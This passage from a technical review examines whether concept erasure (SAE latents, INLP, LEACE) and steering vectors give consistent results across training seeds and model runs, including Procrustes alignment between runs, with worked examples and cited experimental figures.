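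Here c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ measures how similar their patterns of activity are, and r is the ratio of their strengths. The error limit for a pass is 0.25. Even if two latents have identical patterns (ρ = 1), a cosine of 0.7 gives an error of at least 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, about twice the limit. The error falls below the limit only if cρ is at least 0.87. The usual cosine threshold of 0.7 is therefore too low if two edits need to do the same thing. The error takes little compute to calculate, and for about 99% of pairs it correctly predicted whether the encoder's output would pass.

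Li also tried to reproduce the effect of removing one latent by using a combination of latents from the other SAE, but this worked in few additional cases. The plane example shows why this can happen even if both SAEs cover the same region. No fixed weighted sum of the second SAE's two contributions equals the contribution of (1, 0) for every activation, although removing both latents has the same effect in either SAE. Li's result is therefore evidence against copying a single-latent edit from one SAE to another, but it provides little evidence about erasing a concept with a group of latents.

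### Erasing a concept with SAEs from several seeds

Li measured changes in output but didn't check whether a concept had been removed. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) comes closer to studying erasure, using the language model Gemma 2 2B. One of its tests, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as examples in which all the doctors are men. The test then switches off the latents most closely linked to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

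Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design with three fitting seeds each. When the test switched off the top five or ten latents, a different variant removed the most bias with each seed. A team that used only one seed would have picked its "best" SAE for removing the bias largely by luck. But this doesn't show that the amount of bias removed varied widely, because even if all four variants were equally good, three seeds would produce three different winners 37.5% of the time.

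The test itself is also unreliable. On artificial data with known features, it ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. Repeating the test on the same Gemma SAE with new random seeds gave a mean score of 0.174 for the top ten latents, with a standard deviation of 0.008. Some of the disagreement between SAE seeds may therefore come from the measurement. Chanin advises against using this test to compare SAEs.

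Published erasure results often rely on SAEs that other teams have released. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind, to erase concepts such as news topics from Gemma 2 2B. The paper compared switching latents off with weakening them only when their activity was typical of the target concept. With one SAE of 65,000 latents, both methods cut accuracy on the target news topic by about 60 percentage points more than on other topics. But switching latents off raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 4.76, while weakening them raised it by 0.23.

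Fereidouni and colleagues found a similar advantage for partial weakening across SAEs of different sizes and sparsity levels, which is good evidence that the advantage doesn't depend on one particular dictionary. But they didn't vary the seed. The DeepMind team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so comparing SAEs across the collection can't show how much erasure depends on the seed.

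A team could measure how much erasure depends on the SAE's training seed by training ten SAEs on the same language model, each with a different seed. For each SAE, they would choose the latents for a concept by the same rule, switch them off and fit a new probe. They would then measure how much the ten results vary, for both the concept and the model's other abilities. This is practical for small models because it doesn't require training a new language model.

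## Linear concept erasure and its dependence on the trained model

A team can also erase a concept without a sparse autoencoder, by using labelled examples to calculate which directions to remove. The two best-known methods are iterative nullspace projection (INLP) and LEACE. LEACE provably prevents any linear classifier from reading the concept from the activations used to fit the method. This guarantee holds for any trained model, whatever its seed, but it doesn't show whether the model was using the concept. That requires an experiment, and the result can differ between training runs.

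### INLP: remove one classifier's direction, then look for another

INLP dates from 2020. It needs a set of activations and a concept label for each, and works like this:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Project the activations onto the classifier's nullspace, which is the set of vectors that its weights map to zero. The classifier now gives every activation the same score.
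3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations and remove its directions too.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than guessing, or after a fixed number of rounds.

If the classifier has a single direction w of length 1, the projection in step 2 is h′ = h − (h · w)w. In general, if W holds the classifier's weights and the columns of H are the activations, the projection matrix P makes WPH = 0. The final eraser is a single projection onto the vectors that every classifier maps to zero.

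Dankers, Lucas and Titov (2022), in *Can Transformer be Too Compositional*, used 50 such classifiers to try to remove from a translation model whatever distinguishes idioms it paraphrases from idioms it translates word for word. They trained the classifiers on three-fifths of the data, checked the erasure on another fifth, and used the last fifth to count how many translations changed.

INLP's result may depend on the random starting weights of its first classifier. In an earlier example, a layer stores gender twice, as h = (g, g). If the first classifier uses only the first entry, INLP removes that entry. Gender can still be predicted from the second entry, so INLP removes that too, which deletes the whole plane. If the first classifier weights both entries equally, INLP removes the direction (1, 1) and can stop. Both outcomes erase gender, but the first also destroys anything else that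 the layer stores in the plane.

### LEACE: make the class means equal

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) counts a concept as erased when the activations *linearly guard* it, meaning that no linear predictor of the concept from the activations has a lower average loss than the best constant guess. This must hold for every convex loss, including the cross-entropy normally used to train classifiers. The paper proves that activations linearly guard a concept exactly when every class has the same mean activation.

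If all classes have the same mean, no linear predictor can beat the best constant guess under a convex loss. A linear predictor's average output for a class equals its output at the class mean, so its average output is the same for every class. Because the loss is convex, always guessing that average output gives an average loss at least as low as the predictor's. Conversely, Belrose and colleagues show that if any class mean differs from the rest, some linear predictor achieves a lower cross-entropy than the best constant.

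A team can therefore erase a concept linearly by making the class means equal, and LEACE does this with the smallest possible change. The formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the mean activation, W is a matrix that *whitens* the activations (rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction), and W⁺ reverses the whitening. P keeps only the part of the whitened activation that lies along directions correlated with the labels. LEACE thus whitens the activation, isolates the part linked to the concept, reverses the whitening and subtracts that part. Among all edits that multiply the activations by a matrix and add a constant, this one achieves linear guardedness with the smallest mean squared change.

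For a concept with two classes whose means differ by δ, the formula reduces to

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, assumed invertible. Each activation moves along the line that joins the two class means, by an amount that depends on how much it resembles one class rather than the other. Only one dimension disappears. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the commonest tag.

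LEACE also makes no random choices. Its fitting seed affects only which examples go into the sample.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The class means are exactly equal only in the data used to fit the eraser, and they will differ slightly on new data. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the consequences for four image encoders and 85 pairs of attributes in face photographs. Its score, the AUROC, is the probability that a classifier ranks a random example with the attribute above a random example without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

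| Classifier tested after LEACE | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear, on the fitting data | exactly 0.5 |
| Linear, on new data | 0.538 to 0.554 |
| Small nonlinear network, on new data | 0.863 to 0.903 |

When the concept is strongly encoded, the squared distance between the class means after erasure is proportional to d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of examples used for fitting. A layer with 4,096 dimensions therefore needs about five times as many examples as one with 768 for the same precision.

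More examples don't stop the nonlinear network from recovering gender. Suppose that after erasure the activations for women lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those for men at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with all four points equally common. Both classes have the mean (0, 0), so the activations linearly guard gender. But the product of the two entries is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man, so a small network can predict gender by learning to calculate that product.

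*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) uses a similar arrangement of four clusters to show that even a linear output layer can recover an erased concept. If the layer chooses among four labels, it can assign one to each quadrant, and the chosen label then reveals gender. This can't happen with only two labels, under a simplifying assumption about the probabilities that classifiers output. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so its choice of words may still depend on gender after gender is erased from its last layer.

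An experiment by Belrose and colleagues suggests that such leaks matter in practice. They erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and gave them to a classifier that predicts each person's profession. Its accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between women and men in how often it identified their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the classifier on the erased representations, the gap rose to 0.158, so about two-thirds of the improvement disappeared.

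The guarantee also covers only the population as a whole. He et al. proved that if a task and a concept are correlated, making the concept's class means equal both overall and within each task group also removes the linear signal for the task. They tested this on chest radiographs, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the concept was whether a chest tube was present. The lung had collapsed in about 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. Erasing the tube with LEACE cut a linear classifier's AUROC for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. An attacker who knew the diagnosis could still detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.771.

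He and colleagues then changed LEACE to equalise the means within each diagnosis instead. The linear classifier's score returned to 0.865, while the attacker's stayed about the same, at 0.767. The conflict comes from how often tubes and collapsed lungs occur together, so retraining the encoder with another seed would not remove it.

It is harder to erase a concept so that nonlinear classifiers cannot recover it either. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an autoencoder to produce a representation that is independent of the concept but can be combined with the concept's value to reconstruct the original activation. They prove that if the independence is perfect, nothing can recover the concept from the representation, and that if the reconstruction is also perfect, no other useful information is lost. Training on a finite sample may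 not achieve either. The autoencoder's own starting weights are also random, which adds a source of variation that LEACE avoids.

### Testing whether the model needed the concept

If a team refits LEACE in each run, the algebra guarantees that a linear classifier can no longer read the concept from that run's fitting data. Whether the model needed the concept depends on how its later layers use the activations. Networks with identical activations can use them differently, as the earlier example with two copies of gender showed, so a claim that the model needed the concept has to be tested in each run.

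One such test is *amnesic probing*, in which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased a linguistic property from BERT with INLP and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. In one version, they edited a single layer and ran the later layers on the edited activations. They noted that INLP removes only linearly readable information, so the later layers may still use the rest.

A drop in accuracy after erasing a property does not by itself show that the model uses the property, since deleting any part of a layer can lower accuracy. Amnesic probing therefore has two controls. One removes the same number of random directions, which should lower accuracy less than erasing the property does. The other gives the model the property's correct labels after erasure, which should restore most of the lost accuracy.

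*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) used these controls to compare three erasers on BERT. Mean projection, the simplest, removes one direction per class, from the mean of all other classes to the mean of that class. The table shows how often BERT predicted the right word after 45 fine-grained part-of-speech tags were erased. In this version of the test, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and it scored 94.1% without an edit.

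| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy after erasing the tags | Accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |

INLP reduced accuracy to 14.6%, but removing random directions reduced it even further, so the drop can't be attributed to the missing tags. With mean projection and LEACE, removing random directions did almost no harm, so the loss of the tags is a much more convincing explanation for the damage those methods caused. Adding the correct tags back raised accuracy to 92.2% after INLP and to 96.8% after the other two methods.

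Elazar and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about INLP and these tags. Their accuracy was 12.3% after erasing the tags and 56.5% after removing random directions, which suggested that BERT used the tags. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference largely to random factors in INLP, such as the classifiers' initial weights, which affect how many rounds it needs. If they are right, the fitting seed alone can reverse the conclusion about a trained model. But they report only one run per experiment and mention that their repeated runs gave similar results, which fits poorly with this explanation.

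The choice of erasure method can also change the layer where a concept seems to matter most. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech tags from one layer of BERT at a time. INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. Both were applied to the same model, so the difference comes entirely from the erasure method.

Because LEACE removes so little, Belrose and colleagues could also erase the tags from every layer at once, which they call *concept scrubbing*. They fitted the erasers from the first layer to the last because each edit changes the activations that reach the next layer. Erasers fitted separately on the unedited model might not fully remove the concept when used together.

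Scrubbing made all seven language models tested much worse at predicting text. LLaMA 7B's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. SAL, an older erasure method, raised it to 3.24, so a study using only SAL would have overestimated how much the model depends on the tags.

The seven models came from two families and ranged from 160 million to 30 billion weights, so the general finding doesn't depend on one model. The size of the effect is less certain. After scrubbing, the error was 2.25 bits for the Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights, 3.57 bits for the 6.9-billion-weight model and 3.20 bits for the 12-billion-weight model. With only one training run at each size, we can't separate the effect of model size from that of the seed.

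### Refitting the probe

Many studies use a simpler edit, which removes only the direction found by a linear probe, and then measure how much accuracy the model loses. If the loss is small, they conclude that the model's accuracy didn't depend on the concept. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this conclusion is unsafe, because the edit usually doesn't remove the concept.

Jiang trained small four-layer networks of five designs on three tasks: parity (whether the number of 1s so far in a binary string is odd), counting open brackets, and keeping track of a series of permutations. Jiang trained each combination of design and task with four seeds, for a total of 60 networks.

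Jiang removed the probe's direction and then fitted a new probe to the same layer. In 58 of the 60 networks, the new probe scored within 0.02 of the old one. In a transformer trained on brackets, both probes scored 1.000. In a Mamba network, which reads a sequence in order and updates a running state, the score for parity went from 0.987 to 0.988.

Jiang explains this with the example of a layer that stores a label y twice, as h = (y, y). If the probe uses the first entry, removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second entry. As in the earlier gender example, the model may fail or work as before, depending on which entry its later layers use. Because the label is still in the layer, neither outcome shows whether the model could work without it.

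Removing the probe's direction from Jiang's networks reduced task accuracy by close to a third in those trained on brackets, but by at most 4.9% in those trained on parity or permutations. Someone who trusted this simple edit would have concluded that the parity networks hardly used the information the probe had found.

A stronger edit reversed that conclusion. Jiang ran INLP until a new probe did no better than guessing, or until it had removed 100 of the layer's 128 dimensions, and then deleted all those directions from the running network. To compare tasks, Jiang reports the relative loss:

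relative loss = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − accuracy of guessing)

It is 0 if the edit does no harm and 1 if it reduces the network to guessing. Each result also needs a control that removes equally many random directions. In the bracket task, where INLP always reached its limit of 100, random directions alone caused relative losses of 0.31 to 0.64. For parity they did almost nothing:

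| Network trained on parity | Relative loss after INLP (mean ± standard deviation, four seeds) | Relative loss after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.945 ± 0.053 | 0.001 |
| Mamba | 0.464 ± 0.396 | 0.000 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.972 ± 0.033 | 0.000 |
| LSTM | 0.965 ± 0.045 | 0.000 |
| GRU | 0.779 ± 0.404 | 0.024 |

### Same recipe, different answers

These networks started from random weights, so the differences between seeds reflect full training runs. The conclusion is much the same for every seed in three of the five designs, but for Mamba it depends on which network the researcher tests.

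In one of the four Mambas, removing only 23 directions with INLP reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51.4%, where guessing gives 50%, yet the network still solved the task as well as before. The average loss in task performance across all four was 0.464, so the other three must have lost about 0.62 on average. A researcher who studied only the unaffected network would have found that Mamba can track parity without any linearly readable trace of it in the edited layer. Jiang made this edit after the last block, where only a normalisation step and the output layer remain, so parity probably survived there in a form that linear probes can't read.

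The GRU results vary just as much. Assuming that no network did worse than guessing, a mean of 0.779 with a standard deviation of 0.404 is possible only if one network lost less than a fifth and the other three lost nearly everything. The procedure may have caused this variation. Jiang edited the first layer in which parity became readable, and that layer differed between the GRU seeds. INLP also reached its limit before fully erasing parity from the GRUs.

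The choice of layer can create differences between seeds that do not come from the networks. In the bracket task, a probe decoded the answer perfectly from several consecutive layers of the Mamba networks, so those layers tied for best. Trivial differences determined whether the third or fourth layer was chosen for a given seed. Removing the probe's direction caused a relative loss of 0.12 to 0.14 at the third layer and none at the fourth. Averaging over the seeds would have made this look like real variation between networks. Jiang avoids the problem by always using the earliest layer whose probe scores within half a percentage point of the best.

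Jiang then fine-tuned two pretrained language models on parity, using four fine-tuning seeds for each. The ± figures are again standard deviations across seeds. The 95% interval for the mean is the mean ± 3.18 × standard deviation / √4, the usual formula for four values.

| Model | Relative loss | 95% interval for the mean | Relative loss after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.713 ± 0.352 | 0.15 to 1.27 | 0.024 |
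| Mamba-130M | 0.886 ± 0.191 | 0.58 to 1.19 | 0.013 |

Both intervals extend past 1, which would mean doing worse than guessing, so the bell-shaped distribution that the formula assumes is a poor fit here. Both still lie well above the losses from random directions. This is reasonable evidence that models fine-tuned in this way use the erased directions, but the typical loss for Pythia remains almost unknown. For example, the mean and standard deviation would be the same if three of the four models had lost 89% and the fourth 18.5%.

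These losses are probably underestimates. Jiang allowed INLP to remove up to 256 of the 768 dimensions, which was often too few to erase parity. New probes still predicted it with average accuracies of 53.8% in Pythia and 63.5% in Mamba. All four copies of each model came from the same pretraining run, so the intervals don't cover variation between pretraining seeds.

No published study seems to have repeated linear erasure across several pretraining runs of a language model, although a limited literature search may have missed one. The bias experiment by Sellam and colleagues on 25 BERT models comes close, but it changed the training text instead of removing directions. The ten PolyPythias runs with 160 million parameters would allow such a test without new pretraining. A team could fit LEACE separately to each run, check the erasure with new probes on new data, and compare the damage with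 the damage from removing random directions.

### Moving an eraser to another run

In all these experiments, the eraser was fitted to the model it was used on. An eraser copied from one training run to another usually fails, and a small calculation shows how badly.

Suppose the mean activations for women and men differ by (2, 0) in one run and by (1.2, 1.6) in another, both of length 2. If the activations within each class scatter equally in all directions, LEACE removes each activation's component along the difference between the means. The first run's eraser therefore sets the first entry of each activation to a constant.

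This leaves no difference in the first run, but in the second it leaves (0, 1.6), which is 80% of the original length. In general, the copied eraser leaves a share √(1 − c²) of the difference, where c is the cosine similarity between the two runs' directions (0.6 here).

The edit would only slightly reduce a probe's accuracy. If the scatter is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and the classes are equally common, the best linear classifier gets 84% right in the second run before the edit and 79% after it. An eraser fitted to the second run would reduce this to 50%.

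With more dimensions, the copied eraser becomes practically useless. For two random directions in 512 dimensions, the average of c² is 1/512, so about 99.9% of the difference remains. The edit would also do little harm to the second model, since it removes one arbitrary direction out of 512, so a team that checked only whether the model still worked well would not notice that the erasure had failed.

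Even if two models fine-tuned from the same parent had concept directions with a cosine similarity of 0.99, erasing one model's direction from the other would leave 14% of the difference between the classes. A probe could detect this remainder if the concept was strongly encoded. The safest course is to refit the eraser on each model. LEACE needs only labelled examples and their activations, so refitting takes far less compute than training the model. One could also estimate the rotation between the two runs' activation spaces, which the next section covers.

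### Fixing a concept's place during training

A developer who controls the training can decide in advance where a concept will go, instead of leaving it to the seed. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, do this by adding a penalty for labelled examples of the concept:

penalty = 1 − ẑ · v

Here ẑ is the activation scaled to length 1 and v is the direction chosen for the concept. The penalty is zero when the two point the same way. Another penalty, applied to all examples, keeps activations from crowding together.

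They tested the idea on small autoencoders that compress a colour into four or five numbers and then reconstruct it. They assigned red to the first number, using labels for about 83 of 96,064 training examples, and trained 60 autoencoders with different seeds for each experiment. Red ended up in the intended place in all 60 runs. They could therefore make the same edit, removing the first number, in every run without searching for red or fitting an eraser.

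Fraser and Wielopolski measured how selective the edit was by checking how well each colour's similarity to red predicted the damage to it. The R² of this prediction, which would be 1 if similarity explained the damage perfectly, averaged 0.95 across the runs, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The edit was therefore almost equally selective for every seed.

Permanent removal was less reliable. When they set the weights for the first number to zero, one autoencoder lost both red and its opposite, cyan. They then trained a second set of 60 autoencoders with an extra penalty that kept other colours away from the first number. In the model they picked for its selectivity, removing red did no measurable damage to the other colours tested, but across all 60 runs R² averaged 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.15. So the seed still affected how cleanly the edit worked, even though red was always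 in the same place.

The experiments are also tiny. In the first set of autoencoders, the encoder and decoder each had a single hidden layer of 16 units, and colours have a much simpler structure than concepts in language. Fraser and Wielopolski haven't tried the method on a transformer, where residual connections might carry the concept past the anchored layer. Developers would also have to choose the concepts before training, so anchoring can't help with models that already exist.

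## Steering vectors within one model and across training runs

LEACE removes the difference between the average activations of two groups. Steering adds the same difference to push the model towards one group. Within one model, different samples of a few hundred similar examples give nearly the same vector, although that vector still pushes many individual answers the wrong way. In a model from another training run, the same vector points in an essentially arbitrary direction. Researchers can translate a vector between models by estimating how their activation spaces correspond. This works fairly well even between models from different companies, but none of the studies below tried it on difference-of-means vectors from two runs of the same training recipe.

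### Building and adding the vector

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied a standard method called contrastive activation addition. (This is not the Braun who worked on two-layer networks.) The method needs questions with two possible answers, one that shows the wanted behaviour and one that doesn't. For honesty, the question might be whether the sky is often blue, with the answers "Yes" and "No". The team runs the model on each question with each answer, records the residual stream at the answer token in one layer, and averages the differences:

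v = (1/N) × Σ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

Here a is the recorded activation, xᵢ is a question, and yᵢ⁺ and yᵢ⁻ are its two answers. Subtracting one group's average from the other's gives the same vector, which is why the method is called *difference of means*. To steer, the team replaces each activation h in that layer with h + λv, where λ sets the strength and a negative λ pushes the model away from the behaviour.

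### Average effects and individual answers

Braun and colleagues built steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 250 questions per behaviour, and tested each on 500 other questions. They scored the model's raw preference for the answer that shows the behaviour over the one that doesn't.

Steering raised this score on average across all the behaviours but lowered it on about a third of the questions, which reporting only the average effect would hide. The share of questions on which it lowered the score ranged from 3% for some behaviours to 50% for others, so some vectors were no better than chance at moving a given answer in the intended direction.

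The examples used to build a steering vector partly indicate how well it will work. Suppose three questions about one behaviour give the differences (2, 1), (2, 0) and (2, −1), and three questions about another give (2, 4), (2, 0) and (2, −4). Both sets average to (2, 0), so the two steering vectors are identical. But the average cosine between the differences and the vector is 0.93 in the first set and 0.63 in the second. Braun and colleagues found that behaviours with higher average cosines had larger steering effects and fewer failures.

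They also projected the activations onto the line through the two group averages and found that steering worked best where the groups hardly overlapped. In the related master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

These results all come from one model. A team could calculate agreement and separation in several training runs before steering any of them, but it is an open question whether the two measures also predict which *runs* can be steered well.

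### What changes the vector

Braun and colleagues computed steering vectors from different random samples of examples. The vectors differed quite a lot with 5 to 30 examples per sample, but with 200 to 500, the cosine similarity between them was above 0.99. The fitting seed therefore hardly matters if the sample is large enough.

The kind of prompt affects a steering vector much more than redrawing the sample does. Braun and colleagues tried seven kinds, which differed in whether the answer was already filled in, whether an instruction encouraged the behaviour, and whether worked examples came first. Vectors built from the same questions with different kinds of prompt had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Yet they steered about equally well on average, and no kind was clearly best. Redrawing the sample many times will therefore give very similar vectors, but it won't show how much they depend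 on the prompt format.

One reason may be that these vectors mix the intended concept with other components, as Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) propose in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*. They built a difference-of-means vector from unsafe and safe answers, trained a small sparse autoencoder on the individual differences, and found that part of the "unsafe" vector related to refusing requests. Removing that part changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. If different prompt formats add different components, their vectors could point in different directions and still share the component that produces the steering effect.

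More complicated methods have more steps at which the sample can matter. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara et al., 2026) uses sparse autoencoders to steer several layers at once. It links a latent in one layer to a latent in a later layer if both are active on the same prompt and their directions are similar. It keeps the links that are more common on prompts showing the target behaviour than on contrasting prompts, then averages the directions of the linked latents in each layer to get that layer's steering vector.

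They ran the method on the language model Gemma 2 2B with two random draws of example prompts. The overlap below is the number of links found in both draws divided by the number found in at least one.

| Behaviour to reduce | Overlap of links | Cosine between vectors | Reduction (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic text | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.175 ± 0.011 |
| Agreeing with the user's opinion | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.073 ± 0.003 |

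The vectors are more stable than the links because averaging many directions hides changes in which links the method finds. The evidence that the method found *the* circuit for a behaviour is therefore weaker than the evidence that its vectors work.

Two draws are very few, though, and the 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from two values runs from about half the estimate to 32 times the estimate. In the same work, vectors from random redraws had an average cosine of only 0.83 (toxicity) and 0.77 (agreement) with the vectors from the original prompts. When Saadatinia and colleagues kept the target prompts and redrew only the contrasting ones from the same source, the cosine for agreement fell to 0.45 and the reduction in the behaviour shrank by four-fifths, from 0.070 to 0.014. The same change did no harm for toxicity, where the cosine was 0.94.

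### Why behaviour doesn't single out one direction

If vectors that point in different directions steer equally well, which one is the model's direction for honesty? Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that the model's behaviour can't settle this. For a small push, the output scores change roughly in proportion to it:

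new scores ≈ old scores + αJv

α is the strength of the push. J, the Jacobian, is a table of how much each output score changes when each entry of the activation changes slightly. If Jv₀ = 0 for some vector v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect. The set of all such v₀ is the *null space* of J. For example, if J responds only to the first entry of a two-entry activation, the vectors (2, 0) and (2, 5) act alike, and no test of the outputs can tell them apart.

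The algebra is correct for a single prompt, but J changes from prompt to prompt. If another prompt's J responds only to the second entry, (2, 5) has an effect there and (2, 0) has none. Two different vectors have the same effect on every prompt only if their difference is in the null space of every prompt's J. Venkatesh and Kurapath don't prove that such a difference exists.

They estimate the size of the null space from activations on 200 prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, nearly all the variation fell within about 60 of 4,096 dimensions, and they treat the rest as having no effect on the output. This doesn't follow, because 200 activations can vary in at most 199 dimensions in any model. Later layers may also respond to directions that activations never occupy, as in the earlier example of networks A, B and C, which had identical activations but reacted differently to an edit.

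Their experiments on Llama and on Qwen2.5 3B have a similar problem. They added random vectors at right angles to a steering vector and measured traits such as politeness in the model's text. The average score moved by less than a fifth of a standard deviation for every trait. But we should expect this even if a single direction controlled politeness, because a random direction in 4,096 dimensions is almost at right angles to any given direction. Adding it would barely move the model along the politeness direction. The added vectors did change the output in other ways. When they were as long as the steering vector, they moved the model's raw next-token scores 0.54 to 1.05 times as far as steering had.

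Venkatesh and Kurapath also built a second vector for each trait from the direction in which activations varied most. Its cosine similarity with the difference-of-means vector ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the two vectors' effects on the trait differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effects would also be similar if neither vector had much effect, so interpreting this comparison requires knowing the size of each vector's own effect.

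Successful steering doesn't show that the vector is the model's only direction for the concept, or even that every part of the vector affects the output. Steering can still be effective, and a particular direction can still be special. For example, under a single linear map, exactly one of the vectors with a given effect is the shortest. Activations also provide evidence that outputs don't, such as how well a direction separates honest from dishonest answers.

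Steering vectors from two training runs may look different because of components that have no effect, so researchers should compare the vectors' effects as well as their directions.

### Lining up two runs with a rotation

To compare directions between runs at all, researchers need to put them in the same coordinates. The *orthogonal Procrustes* method estimates the rotation that best lines up two sets of activations. Run both models on the same text and store the activations in two matrices, A₁ and A₂, with one row per token and each column's mean subtracted. The method then finds

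R = the orthogonal matrix O that minimises ‖A₂O − A₁‖

An orthogonal matrix can rotate or reflect a space but not stretch it. To find the orthogonal matrix R, take the singular value decomposition A₂ᵀA₁ = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ only stretches, then drop Σ to get R = UVᵀ. Multiplying by R takes activations from run 2 into run 1's coordinates, and multiplying by Rᵀ takes a steering vector from run 1 into run 2's.

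In an earlier example, the average activations for women and men differed by (2, 0) in one run and (1.2, 1.6) in another. The rotation

R = [0.6, −0.8; 0.8, 0.6]

turns (1.2, 1.6) into (2, 0), and Rᵀ turns (2, 0) back into (1.2, 1.6). With two entries, one pair of vectors is almost enough to determine the rotation. With hundreds of entries, the fit needs many tokens, but they can come from any text, without labels for the concept.

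### SAEs and steering vectors on nine training runs

McCann (2026) studied nine pretraining runs of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model with different training seeds in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*. McCann claims that such runs compute the same function in coordinates that differ by a random rotation, and that one matrix multiplication is enough to move sparse autoencoders and steering vectors between them.

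McCann trained SAEs on one run and applied them to the other eight, at seven points in the residual stream. McCann scored the reconstructions by explained variance, which is negative when they are worse than always guessing the average activation. McCann also compared how active each latent was, token by token, when the same SAE processed activations from the first run and from another run.

| Measurement | Without rotation | After rotation |
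|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Average correlation of a latent's activity in the two runs | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Latents with a correlation above 0.5 | 0% to 8% | 15% to 51% |

Without rotation, the SAEs reconstructed activations in the last four of the model's six layers less accurately than guessing the average would. A single rotation restored most of the reconstruction accuracy.

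For the steering test, McCann used 20 sentences per group to build three difference-of-means vectors in the first run: one for positive sentiment, one for a pattern in the use of names, and one for large numbers. When added to the other runs without rotation, the vectors changed next-token predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they did in the first run. An eraser copied to another run does little harm, but a steering vector moves activations by the same distance whatever its direction.

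McCann describes the transferred vectors as having an "inverted" effect, but measured that effect with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and gives only the size of a change in predictions. The vectors did change the other models' predictions, but it is unknown whether they made positive text more negative or just made the models worse at predicting text.

Coordinates also drift within a single run. An SAE trained on activations from the model's step-3,000 checkpoint had an explained variance of 0.91 on that checkpoint. On the same run's final checkpoint, at step 143,000, its explained variance was −0.86 without a rotation and 0.73 with one. This result covers one pair of checkpoints at one layer, but it suggests that a team should rebuild its steering vectors after substantial further training.

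Sharing weights between networks can keep some steering directions similar across seeds. McCann trained a tiny transformer to track nested brackets, then trained four more from other seeds with the first one's input and output weights copied in and frozen. A steering vector for nesting depth worked almost equally well in the other four without rotation. A vector for suppressing the "invalid sequence" signal needed about four times the strength in those networks, and a third, for closing brackets, did much more damage in them than in its own. McCann's explanation is that the frozen output weights fix the direction for depth, but the middle layers can still represent other information differently.

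### Do runs differ only by a rotation?

Rotation clearly aligns the directions in which activations vary most, but the restored reconstruction doesn't show whether it also aligns individual concepts. In the bracket networks, McCann also gave the SAE random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and explained variance was 0.94 to 0.98. Real activations from another run scored 0.98 to 0.99 after rotation. An SAE can therefore score well on inputs that match the mean and covariance of real activations, even if those inputs carry no information about the text.

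The activity of the latents is a better test of that, and by this measure the rotation only partly aligned the two runs. If the runs differed only by a rotation, and the method had found it, the correlation would be 1. It was 0.44, which accounts for about 19% of the variance. Some of the shortfall may come from the SAE, since a latent can switch off completely when its input changes slightly.

McCann's strongest evidence against a pure rotation comes from the bracket networks. McCann aligned their weights as closely as possible, including the order of attention heads, then removed each of ten components in turn. The damage in the first network had a correlation of only 0.52 to 0.69 with the damage in the others. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change the effect of removing a whole component, so these networks must distribute computation differently across their components.

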